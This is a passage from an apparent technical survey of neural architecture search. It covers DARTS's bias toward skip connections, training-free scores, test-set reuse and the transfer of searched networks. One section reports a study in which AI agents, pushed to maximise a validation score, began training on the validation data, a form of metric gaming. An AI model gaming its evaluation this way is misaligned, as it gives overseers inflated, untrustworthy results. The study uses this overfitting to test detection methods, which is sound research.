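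If the search runs for long, it increasingly selects skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. In *Fair DARTS*, Chu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS four times on CIFAR-10, and skip connections accumulated after about 20 epochs. They also ran it on ImageNet, where it had to choose one operation for each of 19 layers. It chose skip connections for 11 layers, effectively removing them, and the resulting network's accuracy was 66.4%. Their corrected search removed only one layer, and its network reached 75.6%.

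A skip connection is useful in the shared network because it works alongside a convolution. Together they form a residual block, a standard design that makes deep networks easier to train. During training, the error signal passes backwards through such a block and is multiplied by

∂f/∂x + β

where f is the convolution and β the weight of the skip connection. A large β keeps the signal from fading on its way to the early layers. When Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, made β trainable in an ordinary residual network, it rose to about 1 whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1. In DARTS, the same benefit raises the skip connection's share, but the final network often keeps the skip connection and discards its partner. Chu, Zhou and colleagues call this an "unfair advantage", one that helps an operation win the competition more than it helps the resulting network.

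*DARTS+* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation for why DARTS chooses so many skip connections. The shared weights eventually overfit, reaching 99% accuracy on the training pictures but only 88% on CIFAR-10's validation pictures and 60% on CIFAR-100's. The later cells then learn less useful features than the early ones, so validation accuracy improves if they copy the early features through skip connections. When the team let different parts of the network have different cells, the first cells consisted mostly of convolutions and the last had many skip connections. DARTS usually uses one design for all the normal cells, so the skip connections that help the later cells appear throughout the network.

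Both explanations led to successful fixes. Liang and colleagues stop the search when a normal cell contains two skip connections, or when the ranking of the other operations has been stable for about ten epochs. Chu, Zhou and colleagues give each operation its own switch, with a value between 0 and 1, so that a skip connection can gain weight without taking it from a convolution. An extra term in the loss pushes each switch towards 0 or 1. The networks found in seven searches with this method averaged 97.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

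Chu, Wang and colleagues instead add a second skip connection everywhere, which helps the shared network to train but is not a candidate for the final one. The added connection's weight starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 during the search. They cite a formula in which the speed of training depends on the squared weights of the skip connections. Early in the search, a candidate skip connection has a weight of about 0.15, and doubling that weight quadruples its factor in the formula. With the added connection, the same doubling raises the factor only from 1.15² to 1.30², or by 28%. The added connection reduced the average error of the resulting networks from 2.91% to 2.63% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.58% to 17.51% on CIFAR-100.

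These successes do not show which explanation is correct, because early stopping both limits overfitting and shortens the time in which skip connections benefit from their advantage. A stopping rule that limits the network to two skip connections also partly prescribes the answer that the search is supposed to find. Chu, Wang and colleagues compare such interventions to touching the test set.

DARTS searches with gradients, not evolution, so the fault is in its evaluation. The skip connections' gain is still an exploit under the definition used here, because it exists only in the shared network. It also does far more harm than the preference for wide cells. The repaired search on ImageNet gained 9.2 points, although some of that may come from allowing several operations in one layer.

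### Predicted accuracy

A learned predictor avoids training most candidates, but it needs examples of fully trained networks. Zhang and colleagues note that some predictors require thousands of these examples, and that an inaccurate predictor can lead evolution in the wrong direction. Their method, DCL-ENAS, gets more from each example by learning which of two networks is better rather than their exact accuracies. With 200 trained networks, it has 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs to learn from, though these come from only 200 independent measurements.

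DCL-ENAS also limits the damage from bad predictions. The predictor guides evolution for several generations, then the method fully trains a few promising candidates and updates the predictor with their accuracies. It chooses the final network only from those it has fully trained, so an overrated candidate can waste a training run but cannot win on its predicted score. The method can still miss good networks if the predictor scores them too low to be selected for training.

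On NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, Zhang and colleagues report gains in validation accuracy of 0.05 to 0.39 points over the best earlier methods.

### Scores without training

Training-free scores take the least compute of all, and many of them measure little more than a network's size. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 published scores and two simple measures of size on every network in NAS-Bench-201. Ranking the networks by number of weights gave a correlation of 0.728 with final accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was higher than the correlation for seven of the 17 scores.

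The team then used each score to pick a network from 3,000 random ones, and repeated this five times. The networks picked using three of the more elaborate scores, GradSign, ZiCo and SWAP, had exactly the same average accuracy and spread on all three datasets as those picked by number of weights, so they were almost certainly the same networks.

The table gives some of the CIFAR-100 results. CoRA-Rank is the team's own combination of five existing signals, and CoRA-Refine adds some training.

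| Score | Rank correlation with final accuracy | Accuracy of the chosen network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.728 | 70.73% |
| ZiCo | 0.797 | 70.73% |
| T-CET | 0.788 | 72.12% |
| AZ-NAS | 0.900 | 69.99% |
| CoRA-Rank | 0.932 | 71.09% |
| CoRA-Refine | 0.951 | 73.32% |
| Best available network | – | 73.37% |

A high correlation with accuracy did not guarantee a good choice of network. Ranking the whole space by AZ-NAS worked much better than ranking it by number of weights, but the networks AZ-NAS chose were no more accurate. A score can correlate highly with accuracy by separating bad networks from decent ones, but a search has to distinguish among the best. In the 500-run comparison described earlier, ordinary random search, which looks up trained accuracies, averaged 71.04% on the same data, and most of these training-free choices were no better.

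Whether a bias towards large networks is an exploit depends on what the experimenter wants. Choosing a large network is often sensible if size does not matter. But its advantage disappears when it is compared with networks that have the same number of weights, so the bias does not help an experimenter who wants a better design at a given size.

CoRA-Refine takes about 1% of the computation needed to train every network. On NAS-Bench-201, it trained 1,000 of the 15,625 networks for 30 of the usual 200 epochs. It extended each learning curve to estimate the network's final accuracy, rather than ranking the networks by their accuracy after 30 epochs. It then used these estimates to correct the training-free ranking of all the other networks. In a space where networks differ only in their numbers of channels, this raised the correlation from 0.747 to 0.894, while the number of weights alone gave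 0.824.

A control experiment in the DARTS space suggests that the learning curves caused the improvement. Early curves raised the correlation from 0.470 to 0.516, but it fell to 0.465 when Yang, Wang and colleagues assigned the curves to the wrong networks. Short training therefore gives useful information about final accuracy, and estimating where a curve will end should reduce the advantage of fast learners.

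### Searches for language models

Designers of language models face the same problem with candidates that take far more computation to train. They often want models that run quickly in little memory, and they can measure or calculate these properties without fully training a candidate. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the search behind the LFM2 models. The search discarded any design that exceeded a device's limits on memory or on the time to produce text, then ranked the rest by how much they improved the available trade-offs between quality, speed and memory. The winning design uses mostly short convolutions, which combine nearby words, and a few attention layers, which can draw on the whole text.

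Speed is an explicit goal here, so a preference for fast models is not an exploit, though it does make the result specific to the hardware. *LLMForge* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for small language models, run separately for four kinds of chip. The four searches produced visibly different architectures, each suited to its chip's bottleneck. Evolution reached a hypervolume (the measure of trade-offs introduced earlier) of 1.05, compared with 0.97 with random sampling instead. A learned predictor guided the search, so the higher score reflects better models only to the extent that the predictor was accurate.

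*Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) replaces most training with a formula. The team trained 170 architectures, fitted a formula for their validation loss and used it to score other designs. This makes a large search practical, but the formula is least reliable for designs unlike the 170. A search can favour such a design because the formula predicts too low a loss for it.

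NVIDIA made Nemotron 3.5 Bolt by compressing a finished model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion while searching for the best smaller architecture (*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, 2026). A small trainable router selected which parts to keep. Its training enforced a target parameter count and rewarded imitation of the larger model. The fixed target removes the advantage that many training-free scores give to large networks. But the router evaluates parts while they still work together in a shared model, so it could overrate a part that depends on others missing from the final model, as DARTS overrates skip connections.

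## Whether repeated use of the same test sets has produced false progress

Training a searched network in full removes any advantage it got from a shortened evaluation. Researchers then usually measure its accuracy on test images that the search never used, but for CIFAR-10, paper after paper uses the same 10,000 images. Because researchers build on whatever scored well before, years of reuse may have produced gains that hold only for those images. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists this worry among long-standing complaints about benchmarks.

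### How much error reuse could cause

Suppose that someone fixes k models in advance and then tests them all on the same n pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the probability that one model's measured accuracy is off by more than ε to 2 · exp(−2nε²). The probability that any of the k models is off by that much is therefore at most k times as large. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives

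ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

The AmoebaNet search evaluated 20,000 models on 5,000 validation pictures. With these numbers and δ = 0.05, ε is about 3.7 percentage points, so if the search had fixed all its candidates in advance, there would be a 95% chance that no score was off by more than 3.7 points. The limit grows only as √(log k / n), so a million models would raise it to 4.2 points. The limit is higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 points for selection inflation because it is a guarantee that holds for models of any accuracy.

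Researchers choose new models after seeing how previous ones scored, and an evolutionary search does the same when it breeds new models from the highest scorers. This adaptive choice can bias scores far more than testing models fixed in advance. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a simple adaptive strategy can bias a score by as much as √(k/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of test examples. For 20,000 models and 5,000 pictures, this gives 2, which sets no limit because accuracy can't exceed 1.

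A made-up example shows how repeated use of a test set can raise scores without real progress. Suppose a researcher submits 500 classifiers that guess at random to a test of 5,000 pictures in two equally common classes. Each scores close to 50%. The researcher reverses all the answers of those that scored below 50%, then has the 500 classifiers vote on every picture. Each classifier now agrees with the test labels slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k classifiers and n pictures, the vote's expected score is about Φ(0.8 · √(k/n)), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to a given point. That is 60% with 500 classifiers and about 94% with 20,000, yet the vote would still be right only half the time on new pictures.

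An architecture search can't combine stored guesses in this way, and researchers rarely try to. But their choices are still adaptive, so the damage could lie anywhere between the two cases, and only measurement can determine its size.

### New test pictures from the old sources

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

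CIFAR-10's creators took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its noun and kept nearly the same proportions in the new set. These proportions can be peculiar, and the most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One member of the team followed the original labelling instructions to choose about 9,000 candidates, and another removed any that were unclear or broke the rules. The team then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining pictures and replaced any near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures.

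For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr, mostly for pictures from the year after the original collection ended, and found 208,145 candidates. At least ten paid workers marked whether each one showed the right kind of object. The team mixed original ImageNet pictures into the same tasks to measure how often workers accepted them, then chose new pictures to match those rates in each class. The final set of 10,000 pictures replicates ImageNet's validation set, because ImageNet's organisers never released the test labels and most papers report validation accuracy. The team finished both new sets before running any network on them.

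Every network did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are a network's errors on the old and new test sets. L_D and L_D′ are the errors it would have on unlimited pictures drawn in the old way and the new way. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the harm from reusing the test set. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new procedure yields harder or easier pictures. The third is chance variation in which pictures ended up in the new test set. It is about one point, too small to explain the drops.

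The adaptivity gap and the distribution gap look the same in a single network, but they should affect a series of networks differently. If researchers had fitted their designs more and more closely to the test pictures, the newest networks would have the largest false gains, and their lead over older networks would shrink on new pictures.

Instead, the leads grew. For the 34 networks tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy in percent followed the line

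new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

and on ImageNet the slope was 1.11. The ranking hardly changed, and no network moved more than four places on CIFAR-10.

The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent, that Recht and colleagues measured. The last column shows the distance between the points on the standard normal curve that match the old and new accuracies.

| Dataset | Network | Designed by | Old pictures | New pictures | Distance on the normal curve |
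|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | People | 98.4 | 95.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | People | 95.9 | 89.7 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | NASNet | Search | 95.4 | 88.8 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | People | 93.5 | 85.2 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | Search | 82.9 | 72.2 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | Search | 82.5 | 72.2 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | People | 78.3 | 67.0 | 0.34 |

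The searched networks kept their advantage. On ImageNet, PNASNet's lead over ResNet-152 grew from 4.6 points to 5.2, and NASNet's from 4.2 to 5.2. On CIFAR-10, NASNet moved from 19th place to 18th. Neither network came from evolution, however. NASNet came from reinforcement learning, and PNASNet from a search that extends cells step by step using a learned predictor. Both searches also ran on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet comparison tests whether people had fitted their choices to the ImageNet pictures and provides little evidence about whether a search algorithm would.

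The slope of 1.69 may seem to mean that newer networks cope better with unfamiliar pictures, but the last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Recht and colleagues describe a model in which every picture has a difficulty τ and every network a skill s, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

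Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new pictures are harder on average but no more varied, every network should move the same distance down the normal curve. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table did almost exactly that. This shift lowers accuracy by only three points near 98% but by eight near 93%, which produces a slope above 1 when new accuracy is plotted against old. A network with a false gain should have moved further down the curve than the rest, and NASNet did not.

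But the test can miss small false gains. With only about 2,000 new pictures, NASNet's accuracy of 88.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 points. Divided by the slope, that is 0.8 points on the original scale, so a false gain smaller than that in a single CIFAR-10 network could go unnoticed. The best of the 214 random architectures led the average by only 0.53 points. The new test sets are therefore good evidence that years of progress were real, but weaker evidence about any one search's lead over its random baseline.

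### Harder pictures or false gains

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their trend lines would look the same if test-set reuse had inflated every network's accuracy by a similar amount. But some of their other experiments make such uniform inflation less likely.

The most direct check was to divide the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures into five parts. Each part served once as the test set, while the networks trained on the other four parts and the old test set. If the designs owed much to the old test pictures, the networks should have done worse on the five parts. A Wide ResNet had 95.7% accuracy on the old test set and between 96.0% and 96.5% on the five parts. Two other networks also did about as well as before or slightly better. All the pictures came from the original collection, so a change in difficulty could not hide the effect. The check isn't perfect, since developers had used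 the training pictures for years too, but it makes a large inflation common to all networks unlikely.

Researchers built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate pictures. One was matched to the original test set, and the other two favoured pictures that more workers had accepted. Compared with the original pictures, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on the second set, and 2.1 points higher on the set of most widely accepted pictures. All three sets had correct labels. Seemingly minor decisions about which pictures to keep can therefore cause a drop as large as the one that might have been blamed on reuse of the test set.

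Near-duplicate images also raise networks' scores on CIFAR-10. About 800 of its 10,000 test images are near-duplicates of training images, and most networks classify 99% to 100% of these correctly. Removing them would lower a network's accuracy from 93% to about 92.4%, so they explain only a small part of an eight-point drop. An architecture that memorises well would gain slightly from the near-duplicates.

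The new CIFAR-10 pictures do not seem harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled roughly the 5% of pictures in each set that were hardest for the networks, and on average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones. The comparison included only 115 new pictures, so it could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

### An evolved network on the new pictures

The evidence for evolved networks comes from NSGANetV1, the evolutionary search whose shortened evaluations the previous section discussed. The search ran on CIFAR-100 with a population of 40 for 30 generations, and scored candidates on a fifth of the training pictures. Lu and colleagues then retrained the weights of the chosen architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the new pictures from Recht and colleagues.

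The NSGANetV1 paper compared its networks with others designed by reinforcement learning, gradient-based search or people. Most were of similar size, and all were trained the same way. When the networks were tested on new images instead of the original test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 8 to 10 points on ImageNet-V2. The ranking carried over, with NSGANetV1 first on both the old and new images, and gains on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponded to larger gains on the new ones.

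Lu and colleagues also tested the networks on copies of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test pictures damaged in 19 ways, such as by noise, weather effects and compression, at five levels of severity. NSGANetV1 was noticeably more accurate than the others, although its search had never rewarded accuracy on damaged pictures. Such pictures are a fair test for an experimenter who wants a generally useful classifier, so this is some evidence of capability beyond the original score.

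Adversarial pictures gave a different result. To make one, the team changed every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, L is the loss, and ε sets the size of the change. Even small values of ε drastically lowered the accuracy of every network. Better architectures brought only tiny improvements, and Lu and colleagues question whether architecture is the right thing to change for this purpose.

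The team tested its own networks against competing networks it had selected. The comparison also included no random architectures from NSGANetV1's search space, so it can't separate the effect of evolution from the effects of the search space and training procedure. CIFAR-10.1 also can't show how closely the search fitted its own validation images, because those came from CIFAR-100. The comparison does show that the evolved network's lead on a heavily used test set also held on images outside that set.

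### Competitions with a hidden test set

Machine learning competitions can be used to measure the adaptivity gap without changing the source of the data. On the competition site Kaggle, participants receive a test set without labels and submit predictions for all of it. The site secretly divides the set into two parts, usually at random. It publishes scores on the public part during the competition and reveals scores on the private part only at the end, so participants can adapt their models to the public part but not to the private one.

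Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private accuracy were close to equal across the full range of submissions. That competition's organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of their test set differed systematically.

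The top submissions are more likely to show a gap between public and private accuracy, because they have had the most chance to adapt to the public test set and because high public scores tend to include some luck. But most gaps among the top 10% were small. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, public accuracy was about one point higher than private accuracy. Two competitions had substantial gaps, but one had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other drew all its data from seven people.

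One of the competitions, on recognizing spoken words, was close in size to an AmoebaNet search, with 24,263 submissions. The public part of its test set had 3,171 recordings. The top submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public one, perhaps because the public recordings were by chance a little harder. But the submissions came from many teams working separately. The candidates in an evolutionary search all come from one population, so they may adapt more closely to the data used to score them.

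Roelofs and colleagues found traces of adaptation to the test set. For each submission, they calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as we would expect from adaptation. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically improbable, and the likely effects were typically below one percentage point of accuracy. An effect this small would hardly matter to most users of a classifier, but it could account for the entire lead of a search that beats random architectures by a few tenths of a point.

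### Networks that make the same mistakes

In the worst case, a researcher can choose among models that make very different errors. Mania and colleagues found that real models are too similar for this. They defined the similarity of two networks as the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Across 66 ImageNet networks, the average similarity was 0.85; it would have been 0.62 if the networks had made their mistakes independently. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the pictures, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

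Chance raises or lowers the scores of similar networks by similar amounts, so testing one more of them is unlikely to produce a new record by luck alone. Mania and colleagues used this similarity to tighten the statistical guarantee on test scores for models fixed in advance. By the standard calculation, about 257,000 models of average accuracy can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures before the risk that some score is off by a full percentage point reaches 5%. When similarity is taken into account, the number is about four times as large.

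They also measured similarity among architectures from DARTS, a search method that is not evolutionary. Twenty random architectures from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%. The 20 that DARTS scored highest had a similarity of 97.6%. If the architectures had made their mistakes independently, the similarity would have been about 94%.

This measurement can replace an assumption in the earlier estimate of selection inflation. For two networks with the same accuracy p that differ on a share d of the pictures, the correlation between their errors is

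ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

With p = 0.968 and d = 0.025, ρ is about 0.6, lower than the 0.75 assumed for the AmoebaNet candidates. The expected inflation from the choice of validation pictures then falls from 1.7 points to about 1.1, rather than to 0.85. Briefly trained candidates may be less alike than these fully trained networks, which would make the inflation larger.

Similarity between models is a plausible reason why reuse did so little harm even when earlier test results guided the choice of models, but in theory its effect is not enough to explain the observations. Under one favourable condition, Mania and colleagues show that the bound on the error for k models and n pictures grows roughly as √(√k/n) instead of √(k/n). For 20,000 models and 5,000 pictures, this bound is still about 17 percentage points, much more than anyone has found, even without the logarithmic factors.

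### Recipes that fit in a few words

Another explanation is that successful designs are simple to describe. A network that exploits the peculiarities of 5,000 pictures must contain information about those pictures. A short description that is enough to rebuild the network has little room for that information.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this with AI agents, which are easier to study than human researchers because a fresh agent knows nothing about an earlier agent's work. An explorer agent repeatedly changed a training program and received the validation score of each new model. A second agent then read the explorer's records and summarised its best strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A new agent, the reproducer, tried to build the model from this summary and the training data,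 without access to the validation data or the explorer's program and records.

The researchers call this output compression. They applied it to eight tasks:

- predicting income from census data
- classifying synthetic gene-expression data
- judging the sentiment of sentences
- classifying CIFAR-10 pictures
- classifying ImageNet pictures
- generating pictures with a model trained on CIFAR-100
- predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer
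- predicting text from Wikipedia

Across the eight tasks, the explorers reached 41 new best scores. Given 32-token summaries, the reproducers matched 38 of them, and the other three were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. One summary for CIFAR-10 listed a plain convolutional network's channel numbers, dropout rate (the share of signals that training randomly switches off) and a few training settings. Reproducers that received a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did carry useful information.

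Under input compression, the explorer learns only whether each new model beat the previous best. Bertran and colleagues adapted this method from a leaderboard that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had designed for competitions. On all eight tasks, explorers given only this one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those that saw full scores, as measured on separate held-out data.

Both restrictions lead to the same kind of guarantee. Suppose a model depends on the validation data only through a message from a set M that someone fixed beforehand. Then at most |M| different models can result, however adaptive the search was, and the formula for models fixed in advance applies:

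error ≤ √(ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n))

With one-bit answers, the message is the record of which attempts were improvements. The first attempt always counts as one, so with at most T attempts, at most (T − 1 choose j − 1) different records can lead to the j-th improvement. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the score is within 2.4 points of its true value at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh. A tighter formula for accuracies roughly halves the 4.7-point bound for CIFAR-10. The gaps they observed between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

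They also tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers to maximise the validation score above all else and gave them direct access to the validation examples. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The agents soon began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, in relative terms. None of these 38 gains survived when a new agent worked from a 128-token summary. This test therefore detected every case of severe overfitting, but it also wrongly flagged six of the other 64 checkpoints (9%).

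This contrast supports the explanation, but the overfitting was unusually easy to detect. A strategy of training on the validation data was bound to fail when the reproducer didn't have that data. Luck in choosing among good models is much harder to detect. The criterion for success is also coarse, because a reproducer counts as matching the explorer if its result is within 5% in relative terms. On CIFAR-10, where the explorer reached about 94%, that allows a shortfall of about 4.5 points, many times the usual gain from an architecture search.

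Bertran and colleagues also raise the concern that a language model may have seen some of the validation data during its own training, which would give it information that neither restriction blocks. As evidence against this, they point out that explorers improved gradually and that very short summaries failed, but they consider data collected after the model's training a better test.

### The description length of an evolved cell

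Bertran and colleagues studied strategies that language models can put into words, such as a familiar type of network with a certain learning rate. An evolved cell is an irregular graph produced by thousands of random changes. It has no familiar name, and a researcher might struggle to summarise it, but anyone who knows the search space can write it down as a list of choices.

As calculated earlier, 98 bits are enough to identify any design in AmoebaNet's space. NSGANetV1 permits twelve operations instead of eight, and the same kind of count gives about 10³³ designs, or 110 bits. A 32-token recipe written with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could hold up to 530 bits, but a real one contains far less because most strings of tokens are meaningless. If each token carried only three or four bits, the recipe would contain about as much information as an evolved pair of cells. So an evolved pair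 of cells is at least roughly as compressible as a researcher's recipe.

The guarantee from the previous section therefore applies to evolution too. If each architecture in AmoebaNet's space has a fixed random seed for training, the set M is the whole space, and the formula gives a limit of 8.5 points with 5,000 validation pictures. With 95% confidence, no architecture in the space has a validation accuracy more than 8.5 points from its true accuracy, so no search could find one, regardless of how many candidates it tried or how it chose them. Letting the search also pick from 20,000 seeds raises the limit to 9.0 points. With a single fixed seed per architecture, the tighter formula for accuracies lowers the limit from 8.5 to about 5.8 points for a network that scores 90%.

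An evolutionary search receives a great deal of information from its validation set, so its only protection against overfitting that set is the small size of its output. Each cycle of AmoebaNet's algorithm identifies the highest-scoring of up to 25 sampled models, which provides at most 4.6 bits. Over nearly 20,000 cycles, that could add up to about 92,000 bits, more than five times the number needed to store the labels of the 5,000 pictures. The one-bit method would therefore be of no use here, but the search's output can contain only 98 bits of that information.

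A limit of several points rules out the worst cases, such as the random guessers that seem to be 94% accurate, but it doesn't rule out a false gain of half a point, which would be large in the DARTS space. The direct checks with new images and retrained networks are more informative than the theory for gains of that size.

The 98 bits also don't include information about the test pictures that was already built into the search space. People chose its operations and layout, as well as the training recipe, after years of seeing which networks did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If those choices suit the old test pictures unusually well, they raise the accuracy of every architecture in the space, including the random baseline. This reuse can make the field's progress look larger than it is, but it should add little to an evolved network's lead over random ones.

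### Fit to the source of the pictures

Testing a network on new pictures from the same source can reveal that it is fitted to the particular pictures in the old test set, but not that it is fitted to the source's peculiarities. Recht and colleagues deliberately preserved CIFAR-10's peculiarities in their new test set, including its share of stealth bombers. A network that recognises airplanes mainly by the bombers' dark triangular outline would therefore benefit from them in both sets.

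The new test set resembles the old one so closely that networks could hardly tell them apart. Recht and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,200 pictures to decide which set a picture came from, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, little better than guessing. They also added about 1,000 of the new pictures to the training data of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy on the remaining new pictures rose only from 84.9% to between 85.1% and 85.4%. Any widespread shortcut in the old pictures is therefore probably in the new ones too.

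If an architecture owes its lead to regularities found throughout Tiny Images, it would keep that lead on CIFAR-10.1, which is drawn from the same collection, but could lose it on images from other sources. Similarly, the evolved organisms' trick worked in every lifetime that alternated food and poison.

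## Whether architectures chosen on one dataset are good on others

A transfer test can show whether an architecture's lead depends on where the pictures came from. Researchers retrain the weights on the second dataset, so only the architecture carries over. For AmoebaNet, that is the outcome of forty choices. The replicated test sets could not show this because their pictures came from the same sources as the originals.

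A network that keeps its lead on a second dataset must have a structure that suits both. If it loses the lead, it may have fitted the first dataset too closely, or its rival's training recipe may have happened to suit the second. The random baseline is therefore the clearest comparison here too.

### AmoebaNet on ImageNet

AmoebaNet-A is the strongest case for evolution. The search chose its cells by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels. Real and colleagues then trained an enlarged version on 1.2 million ImageNet images of 331 by 331 pixels, over a hundred times as many pixels each. They doubled the number of normal cells in each stage to six, raised the number of filters from 24 to 190, and added layers at the input to shrink the images.

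The table compares the result with other networks on ImageNet.

| Network | Designed by | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | People | 79.5 | 32.0 | 81.5 |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 23.8 | 82.7 |
| PNASNet-5 | Step-by-step search | 86.1 | 25.0 | 82.9 |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 86.7 | 23.1 | 82.8 |
| AmoebaNet-A, largest version | Evolution | 469 | 104 | 83.9 |

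The three searched networks of similar size are about equally accurate. A difference of 0.1 points is 50 of the 50,000 test pictures, and the choice of pictures alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.17 points. All three beat the best hand-designed network in the comparison by at least 1.2 points with less computation. Some of that lead comes from the training recipe. Real and colleagues estimate that randomly disconnecting parts of the cells during training contributes 0.3 points. Even so, cells chosen on CIFAR-10 are clearly good on ImageNet.

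It is less clear that evolution is responsible for the networks' accuracy. Three different search algorithms found equally accurate networks in closely related search spaces, so the spaces may matter more than the algorithms. The comparison also includes no random cells of the same size, so it can't show how much of evolution's lead over random search remained on ImageNet.

The 83.9% was a record, but no other model in the comparison had close to 469 million parameters. Real and colleagues acknowledge that other models might also benefit from that size, and say they had not managed to train any that large. The result shows that the architecture still improves when it is more than five times as large, but not that NASNet-A would have done worse at that size.

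Real and colleagues also argue that the architecture "cannot have overfit the ImageNet dataset", because it evolved on CIFAR-10. This is correct for the forty choices that evolution made, since no ImageNet picture influenced them. But people chose the network's scale, training recipe and search space. The choice of scale left little room for overfitting, because the team matched the size of earlier networks and then enlarged the biggest version until it ran out of memory. The recipe and search space are more likely sources of overfitting, since both grew out of years of work on ImageNet. Any benefit from them should also have helped NASNet-A and PNASNet-5, so it would mainly inflate the lead over hand-designed networks. But those two kept their own lead over hand-designed networks on newly collected ImageNet pictures.

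A bigger limitation is that the two datasets are similar, since both consist mostly of web photographs of everyday things. AmoebaNet's success shows that a cell chosen on small photographs can work on large ones, but it is little evidence that such a cell would work on medical scans or satellite images.

### A searched network that did worse on faces

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Architecture Refinement*, describe a searched network that lost its lead. They compared ResNet-20, a standard hand-designed network, with a network that ENAS, the reinforcement learning search with shared weights, had found on CIFAR-10. They widened ResNet-20 until the two had a comparable number of parameters. They trained both in the same way on CIFAR-10, then trained them on a large collection of faces and tested them on three sets of face pairs, where a network has to decide whether two photographs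 show the same person.

| Accuracy (%) | Searched network | Widened ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43 | 94.15 |
| LFW (faces from the web) | 97.85 | 98.36 |
| CFP-FP (front and side views) | 88.97 | 89.99 |
| AgeDB-30 (different ages) | 86.33 | 88.28 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that architecture search "indeed suffers from the architecture overfitting problem", but one pair of networks can't support such a general claim. The pair proves that a lead of 1.28 points on CIFAR-10 doesn't guarantee a lead elsewhere. However, some reversals will happen even when two datasets rank networks similarly. With a Kendall's tau of 0.8, which is high, 10% of all pairs still switch order.

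The three face tests are also more like one piece of evidence than three, because each network was apparently trained on faces only once and tested with the same weights each time. Jiang and colleagues report no repeats, so luck in that one run could have affected all three results. They also tested no random architectures from the ENAS space, so the reversal may have occurred because the whole space suits faces less well than ResNet-20 does, not because of the search.

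Their explanation is plausible, though. They argue that short training during the search favours shallow networks with many skip connections. They also note that a network with 12 layers and six possible operations per layer has about 2 × 10⁹ combinations of operations but 4 × 10¹⁶ patterns of skip connections, so a search gets very little reliable information about each pattern. They therefore keep the skip connections of a good hand-designed network and search only for its operations. On a face recognition network, this reduced computation by 24%, a more useful result than the rise in LFW accuracy from 99.68% to 99.75%, which is about four more correct pairs out of 6,000.

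### How rankings change between datasets

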